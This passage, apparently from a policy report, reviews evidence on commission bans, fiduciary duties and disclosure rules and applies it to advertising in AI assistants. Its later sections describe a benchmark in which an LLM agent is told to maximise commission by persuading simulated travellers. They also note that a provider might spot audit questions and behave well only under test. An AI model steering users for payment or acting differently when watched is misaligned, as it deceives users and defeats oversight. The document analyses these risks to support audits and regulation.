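Outsiders can't check whether advertising influences ChatGPT's answers, but a regulator has less to check if it bans the payments that create the conflict. Finance and medicine have tried such bans with human advisers. They have also tried a legal duty to act in the client's interest, and structural separation, which keeps advisers apart from those who profit from the sale. Nobody assigned these rules at random, so researchers treat each reform as a natural experiment and compare advice before and after it, or in places with and without it.

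### Best-buy lists on British investment websites

The nearest precedent for an assistant that earns commissions is the online platform where people in the UK buy investment funds. These platforms offer about 1,600 funds each, and some publish "best buy" lists to help customers choose. Customers have no adviser to please or offend. *Best buys and own brands* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2019) studied three leading platforms between 2006 and 2015, using confidential data from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

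For most of that period, fund managers shared their fees with the platforms, typically paying them 0.5% to 0.75% of the amount invested. Platforms didn't disclose these payments, and many investors didn't know about them. Some platforms also sold funds under their own brand, a conflict that investors could usually see from the fund's name.

The researchers estimated how often funds joined and left the lists. If a is the monthly chance that an unlisted fund joins and d is the chance that a listed fund leaves, the share of such funds on the list settles at

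a / (a + d).

For own-brand funds, this gives 0.0031 / (0.0031 + 0.0181), or 14.6%. For otherwise identical outside funds, it gives 0.0011 / (0.0011 + 0.0270), or 3.9%. The same method shows what a fund gained by paying the platform an extra 0.42% of the amount invested.

| | Own-brand funds | Funds that paid more commission |
|---|---|---|
| Could investors see the conflict? | Usually | No |
| Long-run share on the list | 14.6%, compared with 3.9% for similar outside funds | 6.4%, compared with 4.2% at the usual commission |
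| Did investors discount the recommendation? | Yes | No |

Analysts at Morningstar, a fund-rating company with no stake in these payments, showed no preference for either kind of fund. This suggests that the favoured funds were not simply better.

The last row of the table is some of the best field evidence in favour of disclosure, because it comes from people investing their own money. A place on the platform's recommendation list brought a fund new money worth about 0.16% of its assets every month. Investors responded less when the platform recommended its own fund, a conflict they could see from the brand name, but they followed recommendations just as readily when a fund paid a high commission, which they couldn't see. However, a brand name is harder to overlook than a small label, and the result doesn't show that investors discounted the recommendations by the right amount.

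In 2014, the UK banned these payments for new investments on platforms. Investors' costs fell by 0.26 percentage points a year on funds available both before and after the change, and by 0.33 points when funds that the platforms dropped or added are included. On a £10,000 investment, that saves £26 to £33 a year. The lists also became more useful to investors, who before the ban could learn little from them beyond what Morningstar's ratings already showed.

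However, the platforms could still favour their own funds, and this bias grew after the ban. It had been modest and not statistically significant before, but afterwards the lists included 11.9% of own-brand funds and only 3.6% of outside funds. The platforms listed fewer outside funds rather than more of their own, perhaps because outside funds no longer paid for favourable treatment. An assistant's provider with its own travel-booking service could react the same way to a ban on hotel commissions.

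The ban covered every platform, so the study has no unaffected platforms for comparison, and its data end less than two years after the ban. The study also doesn't show that the old lists were bad for investors. Recommended funds beat unrecommended funds of the same type by 0.60 percentage points a year over the whole period. In an earlier version of the paper, Cookson and colleagues reported that listed funds paying high commissions did no worse than other listed funds. An investor who ignored the list after learning of the commissions would probably have done worse.

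### What British advisers sold after the ban

The platform rules were the last part of a larger reform, the Retail Distribution Review. From the end of 2012, financial advisers could no longer receive commission from companies whose investment products they recommended, so clients had to pay for the advice themselves. Advisers also had to pass harder exams and tell clients whether their advice was "independent" or "restricted", meaning limited to certain products or companies.

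The FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) compared the market before the ban on commissions with the first two years after it. Sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, while sales of products that had paid little or no commission rose. The mix of products sold changed abruptly around the date of the new rules, so the ban is a more likely cause than the gradual growth of online platforms. Product prices fell by at least the amount of the old commissions.

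Advice became more expensive for at least some clients, and the review could not establish whether this offset the savings from cheaper products. The ban changed what advisers sold, but it may not have made investing cheaper overall.

The reform also tested disclosure, which did worse than the ban. Firms got better at disclosing their fees and the scope of their advice, but clients still had a limited grasp of both. The FCA concluded that the rules on labelling advice "independent" or "restricted" were unlikely to have the desired effect. The ban could change recommendations even if clients didn't understand it, but the labels depended on clients knowing what they meant. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the review judged the ban by sales and the labels by whether clients understood them.

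Clients' poor understanding of fees was still a problem years later. The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) found that advisers charged an average of 2.4% of the investment at the start and 0.8% a year for ongoing advice. At those rates, a client with £150,000 would pay £3,600 and then £1,200 a year, but many clients didn't know what they were paying. Services that charged 1% a year had no noticeably different features from those that charged 0.5%, and fewer than a quarter of firms strongly agreed that competitive pricing was key to winning and keeping clients.

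With the new fees, advisers no longer gained by recommending one company's fund over another's, but they had a new conflict of interest. An adviser who earns a percentage every year has a reason to keep the client and to recommend more advice. Firms that offered both one-off and ongoing advice put more than 90% of new clients into the ongoing service, and the FCA worried that some were paying for advice they didn't need.

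Both reports come from a regulator assessing its own policy, although outside consultants did much of the first. The tougher exams could also have improved recommendations, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the commission ban. The first report said that judging the quality of advice would take more time and evidence. The second found high satisfaction with advice but no clear measure of how much the ban had improved it.

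### Whether small savers lost access

Commissions let people with little money get advice without paying upfront. Opponents of bans argue that without commissions these people get no advice at all, and that this may hurt them more than somewhat biased advice would.

Whether the number of advisers rose or fell depends on the starting date. The FCA counted about 35,000 in 2012 and about 36,400 at the end of 2019. But a Cass Business School study, summarised in Miller's *Ten things the Cass Business School found out about your sector*, put the number at 40,000 at the end of 2011 and 31,000 by the start of 2013. If the two sources counted advisers in the same way, many left just before the ban, and the number had still not fully recovered by the end of 2019. Some may have left because of the exams, and several banks were closing their advice services for various reasons.

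A simple calculation shows why those who stayed preferred wealthy clients. Firms told the FCA that taking on a new client cost them about £1,000, mostly in time spent gathering information. At the average initial charge of 2.4%, the fee covers that cost only if the client invests at least

£1,000 / 0.024 ≈ £41,700.

A client with £10,000 brings in £240. In 2019, 40% of firms had a formal minimum for new clients, and the average client had more than £150,000.

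*Please advise me* (2025), a paper by a working party of British actuaries, presents the life insurers' case against the ban. It cites FCA figures showing the share of firms requiring a portfolio of more than £100,000 rose from about 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. In 2022, 31% of adults with at least £100,000 to invest had received regulated advice in the past year, compared with 2% of those with less than £10,000. Most people who hadn't taken advice expected to pay no more than £250 for it, about a quarter of what it costs a firm just to take on a client.

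These figures show that small savers rarely get advice, but they don't show that the ban is the reason. The survey data on who gets advice begin years after commissions ended, and the share of adults receiving it rose from 6% in 2017 to 8% in 2020 and 8.6% in 2024. The actuaries also describe an advice gap in life and health insurance, where the UK still allows commissions, so something besides the ban must be keeping people away. In the FCA's 2020 research, 67% of those who hadn't sought full regulated advice said they didn't need it.

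The FCA's first review reasonably distinguished people whom firms turn away from people who see the price and decide advice isn't worth it. Some of the second group may be right. They had been paying for advice through higher product charges, and might never have agreed to it had they known the price. Others would have paid for a cheaper, simpler service that hardly any firms offered.

Whether losing conflicted advice hurts people depends on how good the advice was. The actuaries cite research in which people who took professional advice between 2001 and 2006 had nearly £48,000 more in assets after ten years than those who didn't. That was before the ban, when commissions were common, so the gap could mean that biased advice was much better than none. It could also exist because people who go to an adviser may be more inclined to save and may have had better prospects anyway.

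The UK has since changed its rules to reach more people, without bringing commissions back. The FCA estimates in *Supporting consumers’ pensions and investment decisions* that the market for advice and guidance underserves about 23 million people. Since April 2026, authorised firms have been able to offer "targeted support", suggestions designed for groups of people in similar circumstances instead of full personal advice. This should cost less per client. Demand from firms looked modest at first. *'Slow start' expected for targeted support as rules go live* (Panayi, 2026) reported that only 19 firms were using the FCA's service for prospective applicants in January.

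### The Netherlands and Australia

The Netherlands banned commissions on complex financial products, including life insurance, in 2013. According to the Dutch studies cited in *Please advise me*, people became considerably less willing to take financial advice, and those with below-average incomes often looked for information themselves to avoid paying an advice fee. Kramer, one of the researchers, expected an advice gap to open among people who know little about finance.

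The FCA was less worried when it looked at the Netherlands in 2020. It found that online tools and apps had helped Dutch consumers become more confident about investing for themselves, and that going without an adviser was therefore less likely to harm them. The two accounts may describe different people, since a confident investor can replace an adviser with an app, but someone who doesn't understand the products may not know what to look for. Neither account shows what people bought before and after the ban, so the Dutch case is better evidence about demand for advice than about its quality.

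Australia also banned commissions on investment products in 2013, as part of its Future of Financial Advice reforms, but allowed life insurance commissions and later capped them. In 2019 a public inquiry into financial misconduct recommended eventually reducing the cap to zero unless there was a clear justification for the commissions. According to the actuaries, the Australian government instead recommended in early 2023 keeping the cap unchanged, because a ban carried "a very real risk" that fewer people would get advice and insurance.

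That decision shows how seriously governments take the access objection, but it doesn't test whether the objection is correct. Much of the evidence was opinion, such as research in which three in five clients of advisers believed that ending commissions would leave more people underinsured. An estimated 12.4 million Australians had unmet needs for advice by 2022, but we can't tell much about the ban's effect without a comparable figure from before it. Australia had also placed many other requirements on advisers. The FCA found high charges both there and in Switzerland, which regulates advice much less heavily, and attributed them partly to a lack of transparency.

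### A duty to act in the client's interest

Unlike a ban on a particular payment, a fiduciary duty requires advisers to act in the client's interest however they earn their money. An adviser who recommends a worse product for the commission breaks the law even if the commission itself is legal.

US studies have examined how fiduciary duty affects sales of annuities, which are contracts people buy from insurers, usually for retirement income. Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling more expensive annuities. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) estimated in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* that sales of variable annuities, whose value depends on investments, were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

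In 2016 the US Department of Labor put forward a rule that would hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement savings. Sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52%, and sales overall became more sensitive to what the products cost investors. The rule never took full effect, and a court struck it down in 2018, so brokers and insurers seem to have changed their behaviour in anticipation. But a comparison over time can't fully rule out other causes, and lower sales of expensive annuities don't show what every would-be buyer did with the money.

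Some US states already impose a fiduciary duty on brokers, while others do not. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) compares the two groups at state borders, where clients on either side are likely to be similar. It finds that the duty improved the annuities clients ended up with, and tries to explain why.

One possibility was that the duty mainly raised firms' fixed costs, through paperwork and legal advice. Some firms would then leave the market, and average advice would improve only if the worse ones left. The duty could also make bad advice itself more expensive, for instance because clients could sue over it, which would give the remaining firms a reason to improve. The researchers found that both effects mattered. In their simulations, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter.

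This contradicts the common fear that a strict duty must eventually harm the quality of advice more than it helps. But the result for stricter duties comes from a model, and it doesn't show what happens to people who can no longer find an adviser.

### Separating stock analysts from bankers

In the late 1990s, the large Wall Street banks helped companies sell shares and employed analysts who told investors whether to buy those shares. Banking clients wanted good ratings, and the analysts' pay often depended partly on banking business. In 2003, ten of these firms settled with US regulators for about $1.4 billion. They agreed to separate research from banking, to stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue and to give their customers independent research for five years.

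*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared analysts whose banks did business with a company to analysts whose banks did not. Before the settlement and related rules, the first group was more likely to rate the company optimistically. Afterwards the difference disappeared, although the first group remained reluctant to issue negative ratings.

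The reforms also made ratings less informative overall. Optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative, but neutral and negative ratings became more common and less informative. Many banks had also switched from a five-point scale to a three-point one, which removed some information regardless of what the analysts believed.

Several new rules arrived at about the same time, soon after a stock market crash that would have made analysts less optimistic anyway. To better isolate the settlement's effect, Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, compared banks that signed it with banks that didn't. The bias fell substantially at the banks that signed but persisted at the others. This suggests that separation reduced bias beyond any effect of the general rules and the crash.

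The effect on the amount of research is harder to establish. Banking profits had helped pay for research that investors got for little or nothing, and large banks cut their research departments in these years. But they would have had reason to make cuts after the crash anyway. Similarly, it is unclear who would pay for free AI assistants if their advice were separated from the advertising that funds it.

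### Two remedies for drug companies' influence

Medicine has tried both restriction and disclosure on the same conflict of interest. Drug companies send sales representatives to doctors, often with meals or small gifts, to persuade them to prescribe the companies' drugs. Many US teaching hospitals have limited these visits, while some states, and later the federal government, made companies disclose what they pay doctors.

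In *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017) compared 2,126 doctors at 19 teaching hospitals that limited promotion by drug representatives with more than 24,000 similar doctors who weren't subject to the limits. Before the limits, promoted drugs had an average market share of about 19%. Afterward, their share fell by about 1.7 percentage points more among doctors subject to the limits than among the others, a relative drop of nearly 9%. The share of drugs that representatives didn't promote rose.

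Stricter limits, backed by enforcement, seem to have had more effect. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven hospitals that restricted both gifts and access to the building and had a way to enforce the rules, but at only one of the eight hospitals with weaker policies. However, hospitals chose their own policies, so those with the strictest limits may also have discouraged promoted drugs in other ways. The study did not measure whether patients became healthier.

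The evidence on public disclosure is more mixed. *Effect of Physician Payment Disclosure Laws on Prescribing* (Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair, 2012) found that early laws in Maine and West Virginia had little or no effect on doctors' choices between branded and generic drugs. Neither law made the payments easy for patients to look up, so both were weak forms of public disclosure.

*Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared doctors in Massachusetts, which passed a stronger disclosure law, with doctors just across the border in neighbouring states. Prescriptions of branded drugs fell in Massachusetts relative to the other states in all three drug classes studied. The law also restricted gifts, so it is hard to attribute the difference to disclosure alone.

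If disclosure did help in Massachusetts, it was probably because doctors who knew their payments would become public grew more careful about what they accepted or prescribed. Patients are a less likely explanation, since few people look up their doctor's payments and the hospital letters described earlier didn't change patients' trust or attendance. Sah and Loewenstein similarly found in the laboratory that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict often refused it. Disclosure can then protect patients who never read it, but unlike the hospitals' limits, it depends on the adviser minding being seen to take the money.

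### How far the results carry over to AI assistants

A commission on a hotel booking is as easy to identify as a commission on a fund, because it has a payer, an amount and a particular sale. A ban could therefore specify it. Advertising income is harder to tie to a particular sale. If an assistant left travellers undecided so that they clicked on more ads, a commission ban wouldn't apply, because no hotel would have paid for a recommendation. A duty to act in the user's interest would cover that case in principle, but someone would still have to prove that the assistant had breached it.

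The British and American rules also applied to licensed people and firms. An adviser can fail an exam, lose a licence or be sued by a client with documentary evidence. The company behind an assistant would have to take on that responsibility, since the model can't. One advantage is that a provider can change the advice for every user at once by retraining its model, whereas regulators had to change the habits of tens of thousands of British advisers. But the provider can reverse the change just as quickly, so a single check wouldn't protect users for long.

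Researchers could judge fund recommendations by fees and returns, and drug company influence by prescriptions. Hotel advice is harder to judge by a common measure because one traveller wants quiet and another wants to be near the station. Comparing prices for the same room would catch some steering toward advertisers. To detect the rest, auditors would have to compare the assistant's answers with and without the advertiser's payment.

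The access objection is weaker for assistants because answering one more question costs much less than taking on one more client. OpenAI's advertising revenue in 2026 was less than a dollar a year per user, while a British firm spends £1,000 before it gives a new client any advice. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because it uses ad revenue instead of the cost of serving free users, and the company presumably expects ads to pay for much more of the service in future. Many people also wouldn't pay even a small subscription, just as many British savers wouldn't pay for advice they had once received without a bill.

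But if a rule stopped hotels from paying for a place in an AI assistant's answer, the company could still keep the service free by selling separate ads beside the answer. The British ban left advisers no such option. Small savers lost their advisers, to whatever extent they did, because commissions had paid for the advice itself. A ban on all advertising would put free users in much the same position, but a ban on paid recommendations would take away only as much of the service as those payments had funded.

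## Disclosure law and the stronger rules proposed for assistants

If an AI assistant secretly ranks a hotel higher because the hotel paid, its provider is probably already breaking the law in the United States, the EU and the UK. But these laws are older than AI assistants, and most only require the provider to disclose the payment. In 2026, lawmakers and campaigners proposed rules written for chatbots, some of which would restrict the advertising itself.

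### US law and the LendEDU case

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016) explains how the agency applies this ban to ads that look like something else. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and to affect what they do. The FTC judges an ad by its overall impression, so small print may not make up for a misleading layout.

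The statement's guidance on search engines is the closest match to the hotel case. People expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, so the FTC considers it deceptive to add or promote a result for payment without clearly saying so. A traveller who asks a chatbot for hotels presumably expects the same. However, the statement predates AI assistants, and it doesn't bind courts because it only describes how the FTC intends to enforce the law.

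A label doesn't automatically make an ad legal. In 1967, the FTC considered a newspaper column that advertised restaurants in the style of a feature article. The agency recommended the caption "ADVERTISEMENT", but warned that some ads copy an article so exactly that the caption would be "meaningless and incapable of curing the deception". Decades later, it challenged fake news sites that sold weight-loss pills, including some with the word "Advertorial" in small print at the top.

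The timing of a disclosure also matters. The FTC's position is that a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the customer learns the truth later. In a 1976 case, for example, an encyclopedia company's salespeople got into people's homes by posing as surveyors. By the same reasoning, an assistant that recommends a hotel over several turns and shows "Sponsored" only at the booking stage may have disclosed too late.

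The nearest US precedent for promotion inside an answer is the FTC's case against LendEDU, a website that compared loans and insurance. LendEDU called its rankings "objective" and "unbiased", but according to *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020), it took payment to raise companies' positions and star ratings and to add or remove companies. The final order required LendEDU to pay $350,000 and forbade it to misrepresent how payments influenced its content. The order didn't forbid LendEDU to sell rankings if it disclosed the influence.

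The FTC also alleged that LendEDU had falsely claimed that advertisers' payments didn't affect its content. OpenAI makes a very similar statement about ChatGPT's answers. If that statement were false, the FTC could make the same allegation against OpenAI, so the promise of answer independence has some legal force even though OpenAI made it voluntarily.

Proving such a case against an AI company could be much harder. In the LendEDU case, the FTC found emails linking an advertiser's rank to the price it paid per click, according to an account on the legal news site Mondaq. If a model learned from booking data to favour certain hotels, there might be no such emails, because nobody would have needed to ask for those hotels to be favoured.

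### Rules in the EU and the UK

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content. Since 2022, it has also banned providing search results without disclosing paid ads or payments for a higher ranking. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever the technology, so the rule could plausibly cover a chatbot's list of hotels. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a chatbot that names only one hotel.

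The UK also bans hidden paid promotion in editorial content, and since April 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. The authority has already dealt with a version of the hotel case. In 2019, Booking.com, Expedia and four other hotel sites agreed to tell customers when a hotel's commission had affected its place in the results.

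The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label each ad, say on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it, and explain the main reasons why the user is seeing it. A traveller could then learn that an ad for a family hotel appeared because they had mentioned their children. But the law firm Hogan Lovells considers it uncertain whether the act covers AI agents. The European Commission is still assessing the question, and two Italian authorities disagree about it.

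On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The proposal, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), keeps the existing blacklist and adds rules on manipulative design, influencers and personalised advertising. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes an article that would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The similar rule in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms, so the new one would avoid the question of whether an assistant is a platform. For widespread infringements, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

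The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act is more specific about influencers than about chatbots. Influencers would have to label each paid message "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". The definition of influencer marketing refers to traders who use "their popularity among their audience", which doesn't describe an assistant very well. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers who deal with AI agents. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

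### A US bill written for chatbots

The most detailed U.S. attempt to adapt disclosure to chatbots is the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Seth Magaziner introduced in the House on 25 August. It would apply to chatbots and AI search summaries whose operators have more than 50,000 monthly users. Disclosures would have to be in plain language, visible without scrolling, and placed before or alongside the paid content. They would also have to stay with the conversation if the user saved or shared it.

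*Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (Office of Representative Magaziner, 2026) supports the bill partly by citing a study in which almost all AI models favoured sponsored flights over cheaper ones. The study is apparently Wu and colleagues' flight experiment, in which the models had instructions that encouraged them to favour the sponsored flights.

The bill covers far more than visible ads. The table applies its wording to the hotel case.

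| What happens | Would the provider have to disclose it? |
|---|---|
| A chain pays to move up the assistant's list | Yes |
| A chain pays and a cheaper rival disappears from the answer | Yes, but without naming the rival |
| A booking link earns the provider a commission | Yes, even if the commission didn't affect the list |
| A chain pays for material used to train the model | Yes, possibly on every answer |
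| The provider recommends its own travel service | Apparently not |
| A model tuned to earn ad clicks leaves the traveller undecided | Apparently not |

The last two gaps exist because the bill defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange of money, data or something else of value that influences the answer. A company that favours its own service hasn't exchanged anything with anyone. In the last row, advertisers pay for clicks on separate ads, not for a change to the answer.

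Each provider would also have to keep an internal register of the deals that influence its answers, and let users ask whether any answer in a conversation was subject to one. This would help people who ask about ads in the chat, provided that the software takes its reply from the register instead of having the model generate one without it. The bill wouldn't require the provider to publish the register.

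The bill has stronger penalties than section 5. The FTC usually can't seek civil penalties for a first violation of section 5, but it could for a first violation of the bill, because the bill treats a violation like a breach of an FTC rule. Anyone harmed could also sue for their loss or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court could triple the award if the company had acted knowingly.

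Such penalties could encourage providers to disclose too much, since the easiest way to avoid being sued is to put "this answer may include paid promotion" on every answer. The bill makes this somewhat harder by requiring the disclosure to identify the kind of relationship, but it doesn't clearly require the provider to name the company that paid.

If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Other US chatbot bills may also affect advertising. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* has separate columns for advertising restrictions and independent audits.

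### When there is no ad to label

Even a well-drafted labelling law needs a recognisable ad to label. Qiu and Mei divide commercial influence into four tiers, and only the first reliably produces such an ad. In the first, the assistant mentions the chain's hotel. In the second, it changes how it describes a whole category, for example by making large chains sound safer than guesthouses. In the third, it changes what the traveller does next, perhaps by opening one booking site without comparing others. In the fourth, it changes what the traveller wants, so that after a year of travel advice they consider a pool essential.

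Qiu and Mei point out that users can't discount influence they can't perceive. The second tier is already difficult to disclose. A provider could write "large hotel chains paid to influence this answer", but the traveller would still need to know how the answer would have read without the payment. To disclose truthfully that a guesthouse was left out, the assistant would have to name it, so it might as well have included it in the answer.

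Payment for training causes a different problem, because neither the provider nor the model can easily identify the answers it changed. Suppose a hotel chain pays a developer to train its model on the chain's brochures, and this changes 2% of the model's answers about hotels. If the provider labels every answer about hotels, 98 out of 100 labels are false alarms, and users will soon learn to ignore them. If it labels only the answers that mention the chain, it misses those that the training changed by leaving out a competitor.

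US Senator Edward Markey (2026) raised this possibility shortly before ChatGPT's ads began, in letters to OpenAI, Anthropic and five other companies. He asked whether they had made or planned any advertising deals that would influence their chatbots' training or recommendations. He also asked them to promise not to make deals that could use training to steer users "without clear disclosure". The letters aren't evidence that any company has done this. But if a company did, it is hard to see what a clear disclosure would look like.

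### Banning paid influence on answers

A stronger rule would allow separate ads but prohibit payment from affecting the answer. The Hilton ad could stay below ChatGPT's sightseeing tips, and OpenAI's promise to keep answers independent of ads would become a legal duty. Google would probably have to move paid products out of AI Mode's own lists of recommendations. The rule would protect users without requiring them to notice or understand anything.

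Lawmakers would have to define payment carefully. A hotel chain that supplies live prices gives the assistant something valuable, and the assistant can sensibly recommend rooms it can confirm are available. A ban using the House bill's broad definition, which includes data and preferential access, might outlaw this useful arrangement. A narrower ban could let the assistant accept price data from any hotel on the same terms, but forbid deals that require the assistant to favor a hotel in exchange for its data.

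Sellers might object that the ban would also remove paid recommendations that help people, but it would still allow separate, labelled ads like those on the restaurant app. Those ads may have pointed diners towards good restaurants, and they showed ratings that diners could check. A new hotel with no reviews could buy a similar ad.

The ban would still leave providers with a reason to keep travellers looking at and clicking on separate ads. Lawmakers could partly address this by also forbidding providers to use ad revenue or clicks as a signal when training the model that writes the answers.

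### Children and sensitive questions

Some proposals would ban ads only for certain users or topics. The Youth AI Privacy Act, which the Office of Senator Markey (2026) announced in March, would bar chatbots from showing ads to minors or using minors' personal data to profile them. OpenAI already says it doesn't show ads to users who report being under 18 or who its system predicts are under 18. The bill would require this of every provider and let parents sue.

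Providers would have to estimate users' ages, and would sometimes be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the system recognises 90 of them but also mistakes 45 adults for minors. Ten minors would still see ads, and 45 adults would see none. Missing ads does adults very little harm, so the provider can set the system to treat doubtful cases as minors. This works only if nothing else depends on the estimate. If the system also blocks useful features, adults mistaken for minors will want to prove their age, and the provider will end up collecting identity documents.

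The EU proposal is more cautious. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would ban advertising based on profiling when a trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, and traders wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out. This protects privacy, but a provider that doesn't look closely may never be certain enough for the ban to apply.

A ban on ads near questions about health or money has a similar difficulty. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that a model can identify the sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. The provider can again leave out the ad when in doubt, but here users may miss a useful one. A traveller who asks for a wheelchair-accessible hotel, for example, might not see an ad for one because the system has classified the question as medical.

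A topic ban also has to cover ads shown after the conversation ends. Markey asked OpenAI whether a conversation about a personal crisis could influence the ads a user sees later in an unrelated chat. The EU proposal would partly prevent this by banning ads based on profiling with especially sensitive data, such as health data. But EU law doesn't count debts or income as especially sensitive, so a chatbot might still use a conversation about unpaid bills to choose a loan ad. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising doesn't contain one.

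### Separating the ad business from the assistant

Structural separation is meant to remove the motive for bias. Within one company, the team that trains the model wouldn't know who advertises, and its bonuses wouldn't depend on ad revenue. The ad system could read a conversation to choose an ad but couldn't send anything back to the model. A stricter version would put the assistant and the advertising business in different companies.

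The obvious weakness of an internal barrier is that both teams have the same chief executive. Executives who see advertising revenue fall could tell the model team to make answers shorter or encourage more follow-up questions, without mentioning ads. Separation within Wall Street banks nevertheless seems to have reduced bias in stock ratings. It also helps enforcement, because an ad team that wants to change the answers has to ask somebody on the other side, which creates witnesses and emails like those the FTC had in the LendEDU case.

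Putting the assistant and the advertising in separate companies would create a stronger barrier, but the contract between them could bring the conflict back. If the advertising company paid the assistant's provider a share of every click, the provider would have much the same incentives as before. A flat annual fee would be safer, but the provider would still know that an audience that clicks more is worth more when the two companies renegotiate the fee. Full separation would also be expensive for small providers. For most of them, a barrier inside the company and a ban on paid influence seem a more realistic first step.

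### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would require the provider to put the user's interest ahead of its own when the two conflict. This would cover cases that a list of banned payments misses, such as an assistant that asks one-sided questions, prolongs a search to sell more ads or favours the provider's own shop.

DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) proposes a related change to EU law. Traders already have a duty of professional diligence, roughly the care that consumers can reasonably expect of them. The proposal would extend this duty to "digital professional diligence", which a company would breach by exploiting digital asymmetry, broadly its advantage over users online. It would also widen the definition of a commercial practice to cover all the designs and interactions that people encounter online. The proposal isn't specific to chatbots and wouldn't require companies to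 put users first.

Companies can reasonably object that they wouldn't know how to comply with a duty of loyalty, since a court can't determine which hotel was best for a particular traveller. If travellers could sue over every disappointing stay, providers might stop recommending hotels.

One answer is to judge how the provider reached the recommendation rather than whether the hotel was good. Since only the provider has the records, it would bear the burden of proving that it hadn't trained or instructed the model to earn more at users' expense, and that it had tested for commercial bias and corrected any it found. A fiduciary duty improved the annuities that American brokers sold, but those brokers made individual recommendations to clients who could sue them. A duty would probably do much less if nobody could check whether the provider had met it.

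### Independent audits and TourMart

Most of these rules work only if someone can measure commercial bias. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) introduces a test for AI travel agents that earn commissions. The test compares how the same traveller responds to the same trip when a commission-seeking agent describes it and when a plain notice does.

First, a small language model acts as the travel agent, with instructions to maximise commission. It recommends a package to a simulated traveller and writes a message to sell it. For comparison, a template presents the same package with only its price, commission rate and extras. A second model, acting as the traveller, reads each message separately and rates how well the trip seems to fit, how risky it seems, how far to trust the message and how urgent the decision feels. A fixed formula then turns these ratings into a decision. The traveller accepts if

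value of the trip − price + effect of the message ≥ minimum gain.

Suppose a traveller has a budget of $1,000 and wants a gain of at least $50, and the trip is worth $40 more than it costs. If the template has no effect, the traveller declines. If the sales message makes the trip seem a better fit by 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, the formula adds 0.03 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $15. This raises the apparent gain to $55, so the traveller accepts. In the main test, a message could add or subtract at most 5% of the budget.

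Liu used 143 pairs of messages about trips that were close to the minimum. With one model as the traveller, 12 trips were accepted only with the sales message and one only with the template, so the sales message raised acceptance by

(12 − 1) / 143 = 7.7 percentage points.

With another model as the traveller, the increase was 3.5 points, which wasn't statistically significant. In a larger sample of 270 pairs it was 3.0 points and significant.

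Liu suggests that a company could report such a figure as 7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 paired sessions, but that overstates what the test measures. The recommended trip is the same in both versions, so the test counts extra acceptances and doesn't show whether commissions change which hotel the agent picks. It also covers only borderline decisions by simulated travellers, and may be weak evidence about real travellers.

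The test doesn't isolate the effect of the commission either, because any sales message might persuade more travellers than a bare template, even if the agent earned nothing. A fairer comparison would use a message from the same agent, instructed to serve the traveller. Liu's simulator includes this instruction, but the main test didn't use it. The agent was also bad at selling, since Liu's quality checks classified 56% of its messages as refusals or hedges.

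Auditors could still build on the method by changing only the commissions. In half the runs, hotel A would pay 20% and hotel B 10%, and in the other half the rates would be swapped. If the assistant recommended A in 60% of runs when A paid more and in 45% when B did, swapping the commissions would have changed 15 recommendations in every 100. An assistant that always preferred A because it was the better hotel would pass. The auditors could then use a fairer version of Liu's comparison to check whether the assistant also described the better-paying hotel more warmly.

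A provider might recognise the test questions and behave well only during the audit, or retrain the model after passing. Auditors could repeat the test without warning, using questions sampled from real conversations. They could use a register of commercial deals, like the one in the House bill, to choose which companies to test. Auditors would need the provider's cooperation to change the commissions, so a law would have to require that cooperation. A bias from training could remain after the commissions are changed, because the model might favour a hotel regardless of the commission it sees.

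### Paying to avoid ads

Ad-free tiers let users avoid the conflict without any new law. OpenAI sells several, and competition may encourage others. Snyder notes that OpenAI's biggest competitors presented themselves as ad-free after its announcement and ran Super Bowl commercials that portrayed advertising as a threat to honest chatbots.

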